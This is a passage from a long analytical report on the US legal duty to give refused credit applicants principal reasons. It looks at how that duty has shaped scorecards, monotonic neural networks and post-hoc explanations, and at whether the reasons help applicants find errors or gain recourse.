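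The bank can choose among such accounts and has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest. A judge who distrusts the bank's account has no correct one to compare it with. The bank can also design a post-hoc explanation to mislead, but the argument holds even if every account it considers is defensible.

Bordt and colleagues add that anyone with enough access to check a model's explanations could more usefully test its decisions directly. An examiner who can submit test cases can ignore the explanations and look for discrimination in the decisions, much as the CFPB's examiners did at the card lenders.

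This argument is strong for claims of discrimination against complex models, but weaker for errors in a credit file. A lender that refuses a good borrower because of somebody else's late payment loses business, so both sides benefit from a reason that exposes the mistake. A stated reason can also be unacceptable even when there is no single true reason. Montgomery Ward allegedly cited factors that its evaluation had not used, which would be wrong under any theory of explanation. The researchers expected that much of their criticism would not apply to simple, interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

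### What validation and access can restore

A regulator could remove much of the lender's discretion by fixing the explanation method, the reference profile and the reason codes in advance. Bordt and colleagues point out that no such choice is uniquely correct, but fixing one would still stop a lender from choosing whichever method suits it. An examiner with the source code and data could then check that the lender had followed the rule, although the researchers doubt that examiners would have enough staff for this. The lender would still choose the model, which also affects the reasons.

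Accurate explanations can make an examiner's work easier. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that every type of explanation it tested reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, though its theoretical results for the worst case were much less encouraging. It left approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, so an examiner would have to validate a lender's explanations before relying on them to reduce queries.

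An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be uninformative. "Your score was below our cut-off" would be perfectly faithful but tell a refused applicant almost nothing new. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which an explanation must reflect the model and also contain information that the prediction does not. The reasons from scorecards A and B add information to the refusal, but not enough to tell which scorecard the lender used.

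An examiner with access could instead ask for a description aimed at the suspected problem. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) proposes that organisations using algorithms report statistically significant disparities between groups to regulators, but not to the public, before individual complaints reveal them. Such a report is close to a targeted summary, and it would let a lender keep its criteria confidential.

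The timing of such a check also matters. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. It describes rules before training as rigid and rules after deployment as blunt, and identifies a particular opportunity after the model is trained but before it is used on applicants. Applicants receive notices only after deployment. A regulator could require a targeted summary earlier, but the CFPB no longer pursues disparate impact, so it is unlikely to require one about racial disparities.

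## Has the duty changed how lenders build their models?

Some developers of credit scores restrict their models so that the reasons for a refusal will make sense to applicants, and the best-known of them, FICO, has rejected a newer kind of model partly for this reason. The duty to give reasons probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much, because scorecards are older than the duty, and bank supervision and anti-discrimination law also push lenders towards models they can explain. Lenders can now also buy software that produces reasons for almost any model.

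There is better evidence that lenders have adopted rules about which way a factor may move a score than that they have changed which factors they use, though the duty would be expected to affect mainly the choice of factors.

### Scorecards came before the duty

Fair, Isaac (now FICO) has made money from credit scoring since the 1960s. Bruce Hoadley, one of its researchers, described its methods in a comment published with Breiman (2001). Congress did not require lenders to give reasons until 1976, so that duty cannot explain why lenders first adopted scorecards, though it may help explain why they kept them.

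Together, these scorecards could capture complicated patterns, though a person could still read every line. In Hoadley's simplified example, the engineers began with 24 numbers, a customer's monthly bills and payments over a year. They turned these into hundreds of characteristics, such as how often the customer had been more than two months behind, and kept about 100. They also split customers into about ten groups and built a scorecard for each.

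The company then adjusted the points by hand, which it called "score engineering". Hoadley said it did this because of client demand, legal considerations and the need for scores to stay reliable over time. He also said the company sometimes could not use a model "until the lawyers and regulators approve", which required "super interpretability". This is good evidence that law affected the models, but he did not mention refusal notices, and the lawyers may have worried more about discrimination.

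Hoadley also gave a reason to doubt that lenders lost much by keeping scorecards. He built one with 27 characteristics, rather than the typical 15 or so, and on the same data it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. If that result was common, a lender would have chosen the scorecard even without a duty to explain it. However, the comparison used only one dataset, and his employer sold scorecards.

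Logistic regression, a close relative of the scorecard, remained the norm for decades. Equifax's *Putting Neural Network Models to the Test* calls it the long-standing industry standard, and *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) still uses it as the benchmark. In 2018, Equifax announced a patent on a neural network that met the regulatory requirement to explain the basis for an outcome. It attributed the slow arrival of neural networks in credit scoring to that requirement, calling it the "fundamental challenge" in using them.

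### Scores that may move only one way

A model is *monotonic* in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else held fixed, can only move the score in one direction or leave it unchanged. Models fitted to past data without constraints often break this rule. In *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score*, a talk from about 2019, Gerald Fahner, a senior scientist at FICO, gave the example that people who use 40 per cent of their credit limits are sometimes slightly better risks than people who use 30 per cent. The points below are invented to show what a developer might do about this.

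| Utilisation | Points that fit past data best | Points under a one-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 60 | 60 |
| 10–29% | 48 | 48 |
| 30–39% | 33 | 36 |
| 40–49% | 39 | 36 |
| 50% or more | 15 | 15 |

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with 45 per cent utilisation and gives "utilisation" as a reason. She then pays her balance down to 35 per cent. With the points in the middle column, she loses 6 points by following what looked like advice. The one-way rule merges the two bands, so her score stays the same.

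Developers can build the rule into more flexible models. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, did so with steps that can only add risk. One of their features was an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, *x*, where a higher number means a safer borrower. Its contribution to risk was

$$f(x)=-1.094+0.768\,[x<81]+0.595\,[x<76]+0.748\,[x<71]+0.782\,[x<64]$$

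Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not. An applicant with an estimate of 73 gets 0.269, and one with 78 gets −0.326. The training process does not allow a negative number in front of any bracket, so a better estimate cannot raise the risk.

Equifax found a way to make a neural network monotonic, so that raising an input can only raise the result. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of nodes and multiplies them by weights along the way. *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks* (Turner, Jordan and Joshua, 2020), the company's patent, requires the weights along every path from an input to the output to have a positive product. This makes the network monotonic if each node also responds to a larger signal with a larger output. The training process adds a penalty for breaking the rule on weights to the usual measure of error. It can lower the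 penalty if the model becomes too inaccurate, and raise it if the model still breaks the rule.

The patent describes using the finished network to measure risk accurately and to supply "explanation codes". This is some of the clearest evidence that a duty to give reasons has affected a model's design, because the restriction applies during training, before any lender has to explain a refusal. Equifax evidently expected lenders to pay for such a network.

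FICO tested what happens without such rules. Fahner described a simulation in which about ten million randomly chosen Americans paid off 90 per cent of their credit card balances. No scores fell when calculated with FICO 9, the company's latest model at the time, but 9 per cent fell slightly with a gradient-boosted model. Fahner said the boosted model might be a bit more accurate but concluded that it would not make a good FICO score, because the drops would confuse consumers, bankers and regulators.

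FICO still used machine learning in its laboratory. It trained a complex model and then built a set of scorecards to approximate that model's scores, with the usual restrictions on the points. Because lenders across the country use FICO's scores, the company's choice affected far more decisions than a single bank's would have.

### Does the duty require one-way rules?

Regulation B's rules on notices do not mention monotonicity. "Utilisation" would be an accurate reason under either column of the table, and the lender need not tell the applicant which direction would help. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) nevertheless suggests that regulators would hardly accept even an accurate model without monotonicity constraints. It also requires a payment more than six months late to lower the score more than a less late one. Chen and colleagues likewise describe monotonicity as essential to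 the legal requirements for lending.

The practical argument is more convincing than the legal one. Barocas and colleagues note that a list of principal reasons can become useless if improving a listed factor might harm the applicant. Nair and colleagues argue that in every credit model, a change in a factor should move the score in the expected direction, because otherwise the reasons given for a refusal will be unreasonable. They work in model risk at Wells Fargo, so some people who check a lender's models do think about the notice.

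Yet the rule may barely reduce the accuracy of lenders' models. On the simulated card customers in the Wells Fargo study, the monotonic neural network had an AUC of 0.797 on new data, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted one. The unrestricted network did slightly better on its training data, which suggests that it had learned some noise. A lender might therefore want one-way rules for accuracy alone, and Hoadley listed them among the ways to keep a score reliable as conditions change.

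Lenders have also kept some practices that are awkward to explain. Nair and colleagues object to the common practice of cutting a variable into bands, because two almost identical applicants can get quite different scores. In the table above, going from 29 to 30 per cent utilisation lowers the score by 12 points even under the one-way rule. They think no lender could justify such a jump to an applicant. Scorecards worked this way before the duty existed, and lenders still use them.

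One-way rules also do little about discrimination, the other problem that Congress hoped notices would reduce. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that these rules control the direction of each feature's effect but not how the model treats different groups. Both scorecards in the earlier example about recent immigrants could be monotonic.

### Have lenders dropped variables they could not explain?

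The best statement on whether the duty changes models comes from a creditor's officer quoted in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023). The officer argued that the duty forces developers to ask whether they are "comfortable telling the world" that they rely on a variable. Some variables plausibly fail this test, but the officer was defending the requirement and, as quoted, named no variable that a lender had given up.

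FICO's methods are consistent with the officer's account. Fahner said that experts designed a library of about 500 explainable characteristics, from which the company's software picks perhaps 10 or 15 for a scorecard. An odd but predictive variable would never enter the library. Nobody outside the company can tell what the experts left out, or whether they left anything out because of notices.

Public cases provide little evidence on whether the duty has changed how lenders build their models. Amoco and Montgomery Ward stopped using ZIP codes, and Earnest accepted a ban on using two facts about an applicant's school, but all three did so in settlements with the government. Some of the car lenders' models that the CFPB examined used more than a thousand variables, which does not suggest that the lenders had removed many.

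A lender can also avoid embarrassment by keeping an awkward variable and assigning it to a broad reason code. The applicant may then never learn that the lender used it. The CFPB's circular on vague reasons addressed this practice but has been withdrawn, so lenders are probably more tempted to do this now than they were in 2023.

### When machine learning arrived

American lenders began using machine learning in underwriting while the duty was in force. Equifax began offering its neural network to customers in March 2018. By 2021 the lenders Upstart and Oportun were using machine learning to assess applicants, and VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, was using it to score people whose credit files had not been updated for six months, according to FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021). FinRegLab's market survey found that both banks and other lenders were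 using such models, and that many more were considering them.

FinRegLab reported that by the end of 2023, lenders were using machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week. The most common types were boosted trees and neural networks. Some of the most complex models included features that the algorithm had generated and could contain non-monotonic relationships.

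The duty did not stop lenders from using complex models, but it may have delayed their use until someone could compute reasons for the models' decisions. O'Shaughnessy quotes the CFPB, during President Trump's first term, as suggesting that uncertainty about how AI fitted the existing rules might be slowing its adoption, "especially for credit underwriting". The timing also fits, since the software that made Shapley values practical for complex models dates from 2017.

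Another plausible account fits the same dates. FinRegLab attributes the change mainly to cheaper computing, new techniques and new digital data. Lenders may have waited until machine learning was worth the expense, then bought explanation software because the law required reasons. In that case, the duty would have added to their costs without changing which model they chose. The 2025 examinations favour this account for some car lenders, which were using very large models without having validated their method for choosing reasons. A lender that chose a model because it could be explained would presumably have checked the explanations.

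### Uses that owe nobody a reason

Banks also use models for tasks that require no adverse action notice, such as spotting suspicious card payments. If the duty held machine learning back, banks should have adopted it sooner for these tasks than for lending. WatersTechnology's *Show your workings* reported that AI was spreading in fraud detection and derivatives pricing while most banks held off in lending. Chen and colleagues draw the same contrast between lending and both marketing and trading, where a bank can act on a prediction without explaining it to anyone.

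The comparison supports the idea that explanation matters, but it does not show that refused applicants' right to an explanation is the cause. According to WatersTechnology, the banks were struggling to explain their models to regulators and senior managers. Fraud detection is also a different problem from credit scoring. Criminals change their methods quickly, so a fraud model has to adapt faster, and a bank usually discovers a missed fraud much sooner than a bad loan.

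*Machine Learning Uses in Credit Risk and AML Applications*, a survey of financial institutions by IIF, an association of financial firms, and EY, a large accounting firm, shows a smaller difference. Most respondents already used machine learning for both credit risk and anti-money-laundering work. However, credit risk includes much more than deciding applications, so the survey cannot show how many used machine learning for approvals. Respondents listed explainability as a major obstacle, along with poor data and old computer systems.

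A better comparison is hard to find in other countries because score developers sell the same restricted models there. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) promotes one-way rules in Spain as a cure for the "black box effect". Spain also has duties to explain, under European law. The product's spread could mean that lenders want one-way rules regardless of American law, or that Equifax designed the model for American law and then sold it abroad.

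### Interpretable models or explanations afterwards?

O'Shaughnessy suggests that the duty may have led lenders to favour interpretable models, and that it created a market for tools built to satisfy Regulation B. The firms in this market disagree about what the duty requires, and most have a commercial interest in the answer.

FICO and Equifax want lenders to restrict the model itself. FICO warned that machine learning without expert guidance would probably bring "systemic risk, market confusion, and lack of transparency for consumers", and recommended its own combination of machine learning and expert guidance. McBurnett and colleagues compared Equifax's restricted network with unrestricted models and concluded that the unrestricted models give consumers illogical and misleading reasons.

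Academics with no product to sell have made a similar case. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) discusses the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many different models that predict equally well. If there are many good models, a developer has a fair chance of finding a simple one. Hoadley had encountered this at Fair, Isaac, where the scorecards he fitted with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same, so he chose the smallest.

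Rudin also helped build the model with the one-way steps. The researchers tested it on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, and argued that a carefully designed model of this kind need not be less accurate than a black box. To show the problem with explaining a secret model afterwards, they described how a consumer might be praised in one message about their credit score for using little credit, and warned in another that they have too few accounts. Without seeing the model, the consumer can't tell whether opening another account would help. The researchers won an award from FICO for this work, but criticised Equifax and Wells Fargo for keeping their models secret.

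Zest AI, which sells underwriting models and Shapley-based explanations for them, takes the opposite position in *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025). It dismisses the case for interpretable models as the work of "legacy players" and a handful of academics. It argues that lenders compute reasons after the fact even for simple models, and that nobody can understand a few dozen weighted features just by reading the equation. It also claims that choosing a more interpretable model almost always means giving up significant accuracy, which would lead lenders to refuse more people who could have repaid.

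Zest is right that even a scorecard's reasons depend on which reference profile someone chooses. But an unrestricted model, unlike a scorecard, also requires someone to choose how to divide joint effects among the inputs.

How much accuracy machine learning adds depends on which simple model it is compared with. Fahner called comparisons with very simple models "a marketing tactic", and said that machine learning added much less to a well-built set of scorecards. FICO mostly gained speed, because a machine-learning model took one week to match what had taken a team several months. A lender without FICO's staff could well end up with a worse model if it gave up machine learning.

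Lenders can also combine the two approaches. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, whose authors include employees of the card lender Discover and the software company H2O.ai, suggests pairing restricted models with post-hoc explanations and testing whether the explanations are stable. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* uses SHAP to find the most important features of a complex model, then trains a simpler model on those alone.

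The duty constrains lenders' models if they side with FICO or Equifax, but if they side with Zest, they can choose almost any model first and get the reasons afterward. Some lenders have at least shown interest in Zest's approach. First National Bank of Omaha, WebBank and Citizens Bank joined Zest at a 2020 CFPB event on improving notices, according to an opinion piece by Zest in American Banker.

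### Other reasons for caution

Banks have had to explain their models to supervisors as well as to applicants. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. The agencies asked banks to document how they built each model, test whether its logic was sound, and give independent staff the power to challenge it. A simple model passes such a review more easily, whether or not the bank has to give applicants reasons for its decisions.

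This guidance cannot explain why lenders relied on scorecards for so long before 2011, although the OCC had issued a bulletin on credit scoring in 1997. It also does not explain which lenders adopted machine learning first. The guidance never applied to lenders outside the banking system, so if it had been the main obstacle, they should have adopted machine learning well before the large banks. FinRegLab found adoption concentrated in both groups, while small banks lagged. Small banks have less money and fewer specialists, which fits a survey by the credit bureau Experian, reported by Fintech News, in which time and resources were the most commonly named barrier to machine learning, cited by 55 per cent of respondents.

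The regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds both the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers other AI models, as the financial consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

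The effects of anti-discrimination law are harder to separate from those of the duty, because a court might often object to the same variables that would look bad in a notice. Lenders have traditionally looked for the variables that cause the largest disparities between groups and tested whether they could remove them without losing much accuracy. A lender that dropped ZIP code from its model in 2015 might have done so to avoid listing it in notices, to reduce the risk of a discrimination claim, or both.

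### How a study could isolate the duty's effect

None of this research isolates the effect of the duty. Developers' accounts show that they considered explanations, but not what they would have built if they had not had to explain decisions to applicants.

Changes in 2026 allow a partial test of whether the duty to give reasons has restrained lenders' models. The model-risk guidance lost most of its force in April and Regulation B lost its effects test in July, while the duty stayed the same. If banks now adopt unrestricted models much faster than before, the guidance and the effects test probably limited lenders' choice of models more than the duty did. If they don't, the duty becomes a more likely explanation for their restraint, but so do habit, state law and the fear that a later government will reverse the changes. Researchers would need confidential records of lenders' models from before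 and after the changes.

Researchers could also compare models within one bank. A bank that predicts default to decide applications may use a separate model to forecast losses on existing loans, which doesn't require notices. Differences in the two models' features and one-way rules could help show whether the notice duty affects model design, especially for variables that are hard to explain but raise no concern about discrimination. Regulation B's weaker notice rule for businesses with revenue above $1 million could allow another comparison, but a lender may well use the same model for businesses above and below that threshold.

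The cleanest test would be an experiment in which researchers give the same loan data to many teams of developers and tell a random half that every refused applicant will receive the principal reasons. All the teams would have to follow the same rules on discrimination and documentation. The researchers could then run the finished models on new applicants and measure how much more often decisions differed between the two halves than among teams with the same instructions. Developers used to working under Regulation B might add one-way rules out of habit in either group, so at least some of the teams should come from outside lending.

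## What can a refused applicant do with the reasons?

Reasons might help refused applicants even if the duty to give them leaves a lender's model unchanged. An applicant could use them to understand the decision, find a mistake in her credit file, or change her finances so that she qualifies later. People who dispute mistakes often get them corrected, but few refused applicants seem to try. A large experiment found that information about their credit can change how people manage debt, though the information tested was mainly credit scores. Tests on public lending data suggest that an applicant often could not reverse a refusal by changing any single factor named as a reason.

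### Do people know what the reasons mean?

Congress hoped that refused applicants would learn from the reasons where their credit falls short. But an applicant given a reason such as "utilisation" can learn this only if she knows how utilisation affects a score.

In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,578 randomly chosen adults. According to the GAO's *Credit Reporting Literacy* (2005), 70 per cent could pick out the definition of a credit score, but only 28 per cent could name a number within the range of possible scores. Most knew that skipping loan payments or paying a credit card late would lower a score, but about half did not know that using all of their available credit would also lower it.

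A notice that listed late payments would therefore have made sense to most people, but one that listed utilisation might have puzzled half. The survey measured general knowledge and respondents saw no notices, so it does not show how many applicants understood theirs. People with little experience of credit did worse on the survey, and they are also likely to be refused more often because a short credit history counts against them.

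### How common are errors, and who finds them?

In an FTC study completed in 2012, 1,001 people chosen to resemble the general public checked their reports from the three national credit bureaus with a researcher's help. One in four found an error that might affect their score, and one in five disputed an error and got a bureau to correct it. Most corrections had little effect on scores. Slightly more than one in ten participants saw their score change, about one in 20 saw it change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 saw it change by more than 100.

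Consumer Reports' *Almost Half of Participants in Credit Checkup Study Find Errors* (2024) gives a higher figure, with 44 per cent of the volunteers who managed to check a report finding an error, but people who suspected a problem were probably more likely to volunteer. Damaging errors may also be more common among refused applicants than among the general public, because they make refusal more likely.

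Much less is known about how many refused applicants look for errors. In 1991 the credit bureaus' trade association commissioned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to find out what happened to 15,703 people after five lenders refused them credit and sent them notices. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Sections 318 and 319* (2004) gives the results.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all those refused |
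|---|---|---|
| Refused and sent a notice | 15,703 | 100% |
| Asked for their credit report | 1,223 | 7.8% |
| Disputed something in it | 304 | 1.9% |
| Had the application reconsidered | 267 | 1.7% |
| Had the refusal reversed | 36 | 0.2% |

About one in seven of the reconsidered applications succeeded, so disputing a refusal was well worth it. But the lenders reconsidered because Arthur Andersen asked them to, and they might have reversed fewer refusals without the study.

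More applicants dropped out at an earlier step, where 92 per cent never asked for their report. If 5 per cent of the 15,703 had errors that lowered their credit scores by more than 25 points, as in the FTC's later sample of the public, that would be nearly 800 people. Many of them would still not have qualified after a correction, and some errors would have been in reports that the lender never used. Even so, corrections would probably have helped many more people than the 36 whose decisions were reversed.

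The study had no comparison group of refused applicants without notices, so it can't show whether notices led people to check. In 2003 the trade association, by then called the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), estimated that consumers received about 16 million of their own reports a year, 84 per cent of them after an adverse action notice. But the CDIA gave the GAO a total of 57.4 million for 2003, which would make the share prompted by notices much smaller. Another 2003 survey, cited by the GAO, found that only 10 per cent of respondents had looked at their report because a lender had denied them credit. Congress has since entitled everyone to a free report from each national bureau every year, so people no longer need a refusal to get a free one.

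Newer data are also ambiguous. Using the CFPB's sample of about five million credit records, Sandler (2021) found in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* that people who disputed accounts tended to have lower scores than those who didn't. Sandler suggests that adverse action notices may be one reason, because people with low scores are refused more often. They may also have more errors to dispute. Disputes about car loans were more than three times as common in mostly Black neighbourhoods as in mostly white ones (2.8 per cent of loans against 0.8). Differences in age, score and local income explained only part of this gap.

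None of these figures separates the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the notice. When a lender relies on a credit report, it must also tell the applicant about the right to a free copy, and that alone may prompt some people to check it.

### What happens after a dispute?

Disputes often lead to some change. In the CDIA's figures for 2003, the company that had supplied the information confirmed it in 46 per cent of disputes, changed it in 27 per cent and had it deleted in 10.5 per cent. In another 16 per cent, the bureau deleted the information because the 30-day limit for resolving the dispute had expired.

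A confirmation does not prove that the information is right, because the company is checking its own records. In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 people from its earlier study whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed some of the information was wrong, and half of the 84 planned to give up. For a time, complaining to the CFPB was even less likely to help. According to the CFPB (2023), the share of complaints about the bureaus that ended in relief, usually a change to the report, fell from nearly 25 per cent in 2019 to less than 2 per cent. The bureaus' replies later became more substantive.

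An applicant may also receive a different report from the one the lender saw. Suppose a lender enters incomplete details for Jane A. Smith, and the bureau sends it the file of Jane B. Smith, who often pays late. When Jane A. requests her report, she has to give more details to prove who she is, so the bureau is more likely to find the right file. Her report shows no late payments, and the reason on her notice may be the only sign that the lender saw someone else's report.

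The FTC studied whether to require that applicants receive the same report as the lender. It concluded that such mix-ups seemed uncommon and the benefit was unclear, while storing and sending the reports could be costly.

### Does seeing a score change behaviour?

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with 406,994 customers of the student lender Sallie Mae. All of them could see their FICO score on the lender's website. About 90 per cent, chosen at random, also received emails telling them their score was available. Most of this group received an email every quarter for two years.

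After a year, the share of borrowers who had viewed their score was 8 percentage points higher because of the emails. The emails also reduced the share with a payment at least 30 days late by 0.7 percentage points, from 17.5 per cent in the control group. They raised the average score by 0.7 points, and the share of borrowers with a score above 620, a common minimum for mortgages, by just under half a percentage point.

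These averages include many people who never opened an email. For borrowers who viewed their score because of the emails, the researchers estimated that late payments fell by 9 percentage points and scores rose by 8.2 points. These estimates assume that the emails worked only by getting people to view their scores, but an email from a lender might also remind someone to pay a bill. The effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, though most of the gain in scores remained.

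The page also showed two reason codes, so the reasons might have caused some of the improvement. About 30 per cent of borrowers saw a reason they could not act on directly, such as how long their accounts had been open. But late payments fell even among borrowers who saw no reason they could act on, and among those whose reasons did not mention late payments. The reasons therefore cannot explain the whole effect, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the score.

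A borrower can learn from her score how she stands overall, but not what to change. A reason identifies a factor without showing how close she is to qualifying. In a follow-up survey, borrowers who had received the emails were 7 percentage points more likely to know the range their score was in, and fewer of them overestimated it. They were no better at identifying what helps or harms a score, because nearly everyone already knew. Only 3,511 people responded, but their answers suggest that the emails helped by informing borrowers of their standing, not by advising them how to improve it.

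Applicants refused based on a credit score usually get the score and its key factors, so their notice resembles the page in the experiment. They see it only once, but that may be enough. Some borrowers in the experiment stopped getting emails after three quarters, and a year later their finances were not significantly different from those of borrowers who still got them. However, the participants were existing borrowers with an average age of 25, and people who have just been refused may respond differently.

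### Could changing a listed factor reverse the refusal?

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) introduced recourse, the ability to change a model's decision by changing things within one's control, as something researchers should measure. They argued that people should have recourse and that transparency does not guarantee it. A lender could publish its entire scorecard and still refuse some people whatever they did, because the scorecard counts facts they cannot change, such as age.

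Ustun and his co-authors treated recourse as a search for the easiest change that would get an applicant approved. For a model *f* and an applicant with features *x*, the search looks for the change *a* that solves

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

Here +1 means approval, the cost measures how hard a change is, and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to that applicant, which excludes impossible ones such as getting younger or holding half a credit card. In experiments on linear models, which include logistic regression, software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change that would lead to approval or prove that none existed. The researchers proposed adding a list of such changes to the adverse action notice. One applicant's list might include reducing her credit cards from five to three, or her debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

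Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested the features that lenders would give as reasons using their usual methods. For each feature, they calculated what share of the possible changes to it would get the applicant approved. They held other features constant unless those had to change too, as age does when a credit history gets longer.

In the paper's example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Getting a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

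The researchers then trained models on three public datasets and used SHAP and LIME to list four features for each refused applicant. The table shows how often no change to a single listed feature would have reversed the refusal.

| Data and model | Applicants with no way to pass | Applicants who could pass by changing one feature | SHAP lists on which no feature works alone | LIME lists on which no feature works alone |
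|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 22% | 41% | 77% | 93% |
| Home-equity credit, boosted trees | 53% | 25% | 82% | 93% |
| German loans, logistic regression | 7% | 74% | 100% | 92% |
| German loans, boosted trees | 12% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| Kaggle competition data, logistic regression | 16% | 72% | 47% | 66% |
| Kaggle competition data, boosted trees | 12% | 76% | 43% | 42% |

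Cheon and colleagues call such lists "reasons without recourse". Some of the failures come from the model, not the explanation. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 59 per cent of refused applicants could not have passed by changing any single feature, so no list could have given them one that worked. For the other 41 per cent, SHAP identified at least one feature that would have worked in 55 per cent of cases. On the German data it identified one for almost nobody, partly because people could change only 9 of the 36 features. Limiting SHAP to those nine reduced the failure rate for logistic regression from 100 to 65 per cent.

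The test changes only one feature at a time, which makes it too strict, since an applicant who improved all four listed factors might pass even though none was enough alone. It is also lenient in one way, because it counts a feature as useful if any possible value would work, even one the applicant could not realistically reach.

A second test, with boosted trees and the exact values in the Kaggle data, found stranger problems. One applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit, and the model would have approved them at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another had a monthly income of 4,100 and, with nothing else changed, could have been approved only if that income fell by at least 581. Fewer than 7 per cent of the lists included any feature that worked in the direction people would expect and kept working beyond some threshold.

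These models had no one-way rules like those FICO and Equifax use. Such rules would prevent both cases, but they cannot help an applicant who has no way to pass.

Cheon and colleagues would list only features that could reverse the refusal on their own. If no change could help an applicant, they would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. American lenders could not replace their notices with such lists, because Regulation B does not let them leave out a principal reason. Withholding the reasons could also harm applicants. Barocas and colleagues argue that someone refused because of a characteristic they can't control may need to know this to challenge the decision. A lender could avoid both problems by giving the principal reasons and adding a separate list of changes that would reverse the refusal, as Ustun and his co-authors proposed.

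### From a factor to something an applicant can do

A list of changes that would lead the model to approve an applicant may still be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions behind such lists, the first being that each feature corresponds to an action. But an applicant could raise her income by working more hours, asking for a raise or finding a new job, and each would affect the rest of her application differently.

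A refused applicant may not be able to change one feature without changing others. Suppose an applicant for a car loan scored 135 when she needed 150. Her score included 45 points for six years in her job and 40 for her debt relative to her income. If she moved to a better-paid job, she might earn the full 60 points for debt relative to income, which alone would bring her to 155. But if a new job earned only 10 points for time in the job, her total would fall to 120. A raise from her current employer might have improved her points for debt without reducing those for time in the job.

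Which change is easiest also depends on the applicant. A method that uses only the spread of values in the data might treat an extra $5,000 of income as equivalent to another year in a job, even though one applicant could get the raise next week and another never could. To give better advice, the lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which she may not want to share. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the applicant would have to give up privacy to get advice meant to increase her control over her life.

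The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same while the applicant acts on it. Lenders retrain their models as the economy and borrowers change, so someone who spends a year paying off debt may then be judged by a different model. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat an explanation as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve an applicant who made the stated changes even if its model had changed. This would protect the applicant but leave the lender with the risk that a recession makes her a worse borrower in the meantime. An ordinary adverse action notice could not serve as such a promise, because a reason like "debt relative to income" doesn't state what ratio the applicant must reach.

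The terms of a loan matter as well as approval. The changes that would qualify someone for an expensive loan may differ from those that would qualify her for a cheap one. A lender that chooses which changes to describe could choose those that lead to the loan that earns it the most interest.

### Would better advice invite gaming?

Lenders have a reason to avoid precise advice, because applicants might change what the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. Someone told to reduce her card balance to $1,000 could borrow the money from a relative, whose loan would not appear in her credit file. The file would show less debt, although she owed as much as before. If many people did this, card balances would predict repayment less well.

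Some people already try to improve their scores by removing accurate information. The FTC warned that unscrupulous credit repair firms dispute accurate entries, which can make credit reports less reliable. A dispute over an accurate entry can succeed if the company that supplied the entry does not respond in time. The CDIA reports that 45 per cent of submissions to the CFPB's complaint portal appear to use a template, and considers this a sign that credit repair companies are behind them. However, the CDIA represents the companies that receive these complaints. Using a template also does not mean a complaint is false, and the FTC publishes a sample dispute letter for consumers.

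Barocas and colleagues reply that gaming is another case of the gap between features and actions. The lender names a feature and assumes that the applicant will change it as intended, but there are other ways to change it. On this view, the solution is to use features that help cause repayment. An applicant who reduces her total debt has more money left for the new loan, whatever her motive.

Such features may be hard to find. The alternative is to use features that people can't change. Ustun and colleagues note that these may make a model harder to manipulate, but they can also leave an applicant with no recourse.

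Vague notices probably do little to stop applicants from gaming the standard factors, because the broad components of a FICO score are public and most people already know that late payments lower it. Gaming is a stronger objection to disclosing unusual factors. If a lender marked people down for shopping at a particular store, an applicant who learned this could shop elsewhere.

Precise advice could also expose the lender's model. An applicant who could test many changes with an online tool would learn how the model worked, and Barocas and colleagues think firms are unlikely to adopt tools that don't protect their trade secrets. A lender would reveal much less by giving each refused applicant one target, checked against its model, and honouring that target for six months or a year.

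## Do laws that demand more than a list of factors work better?

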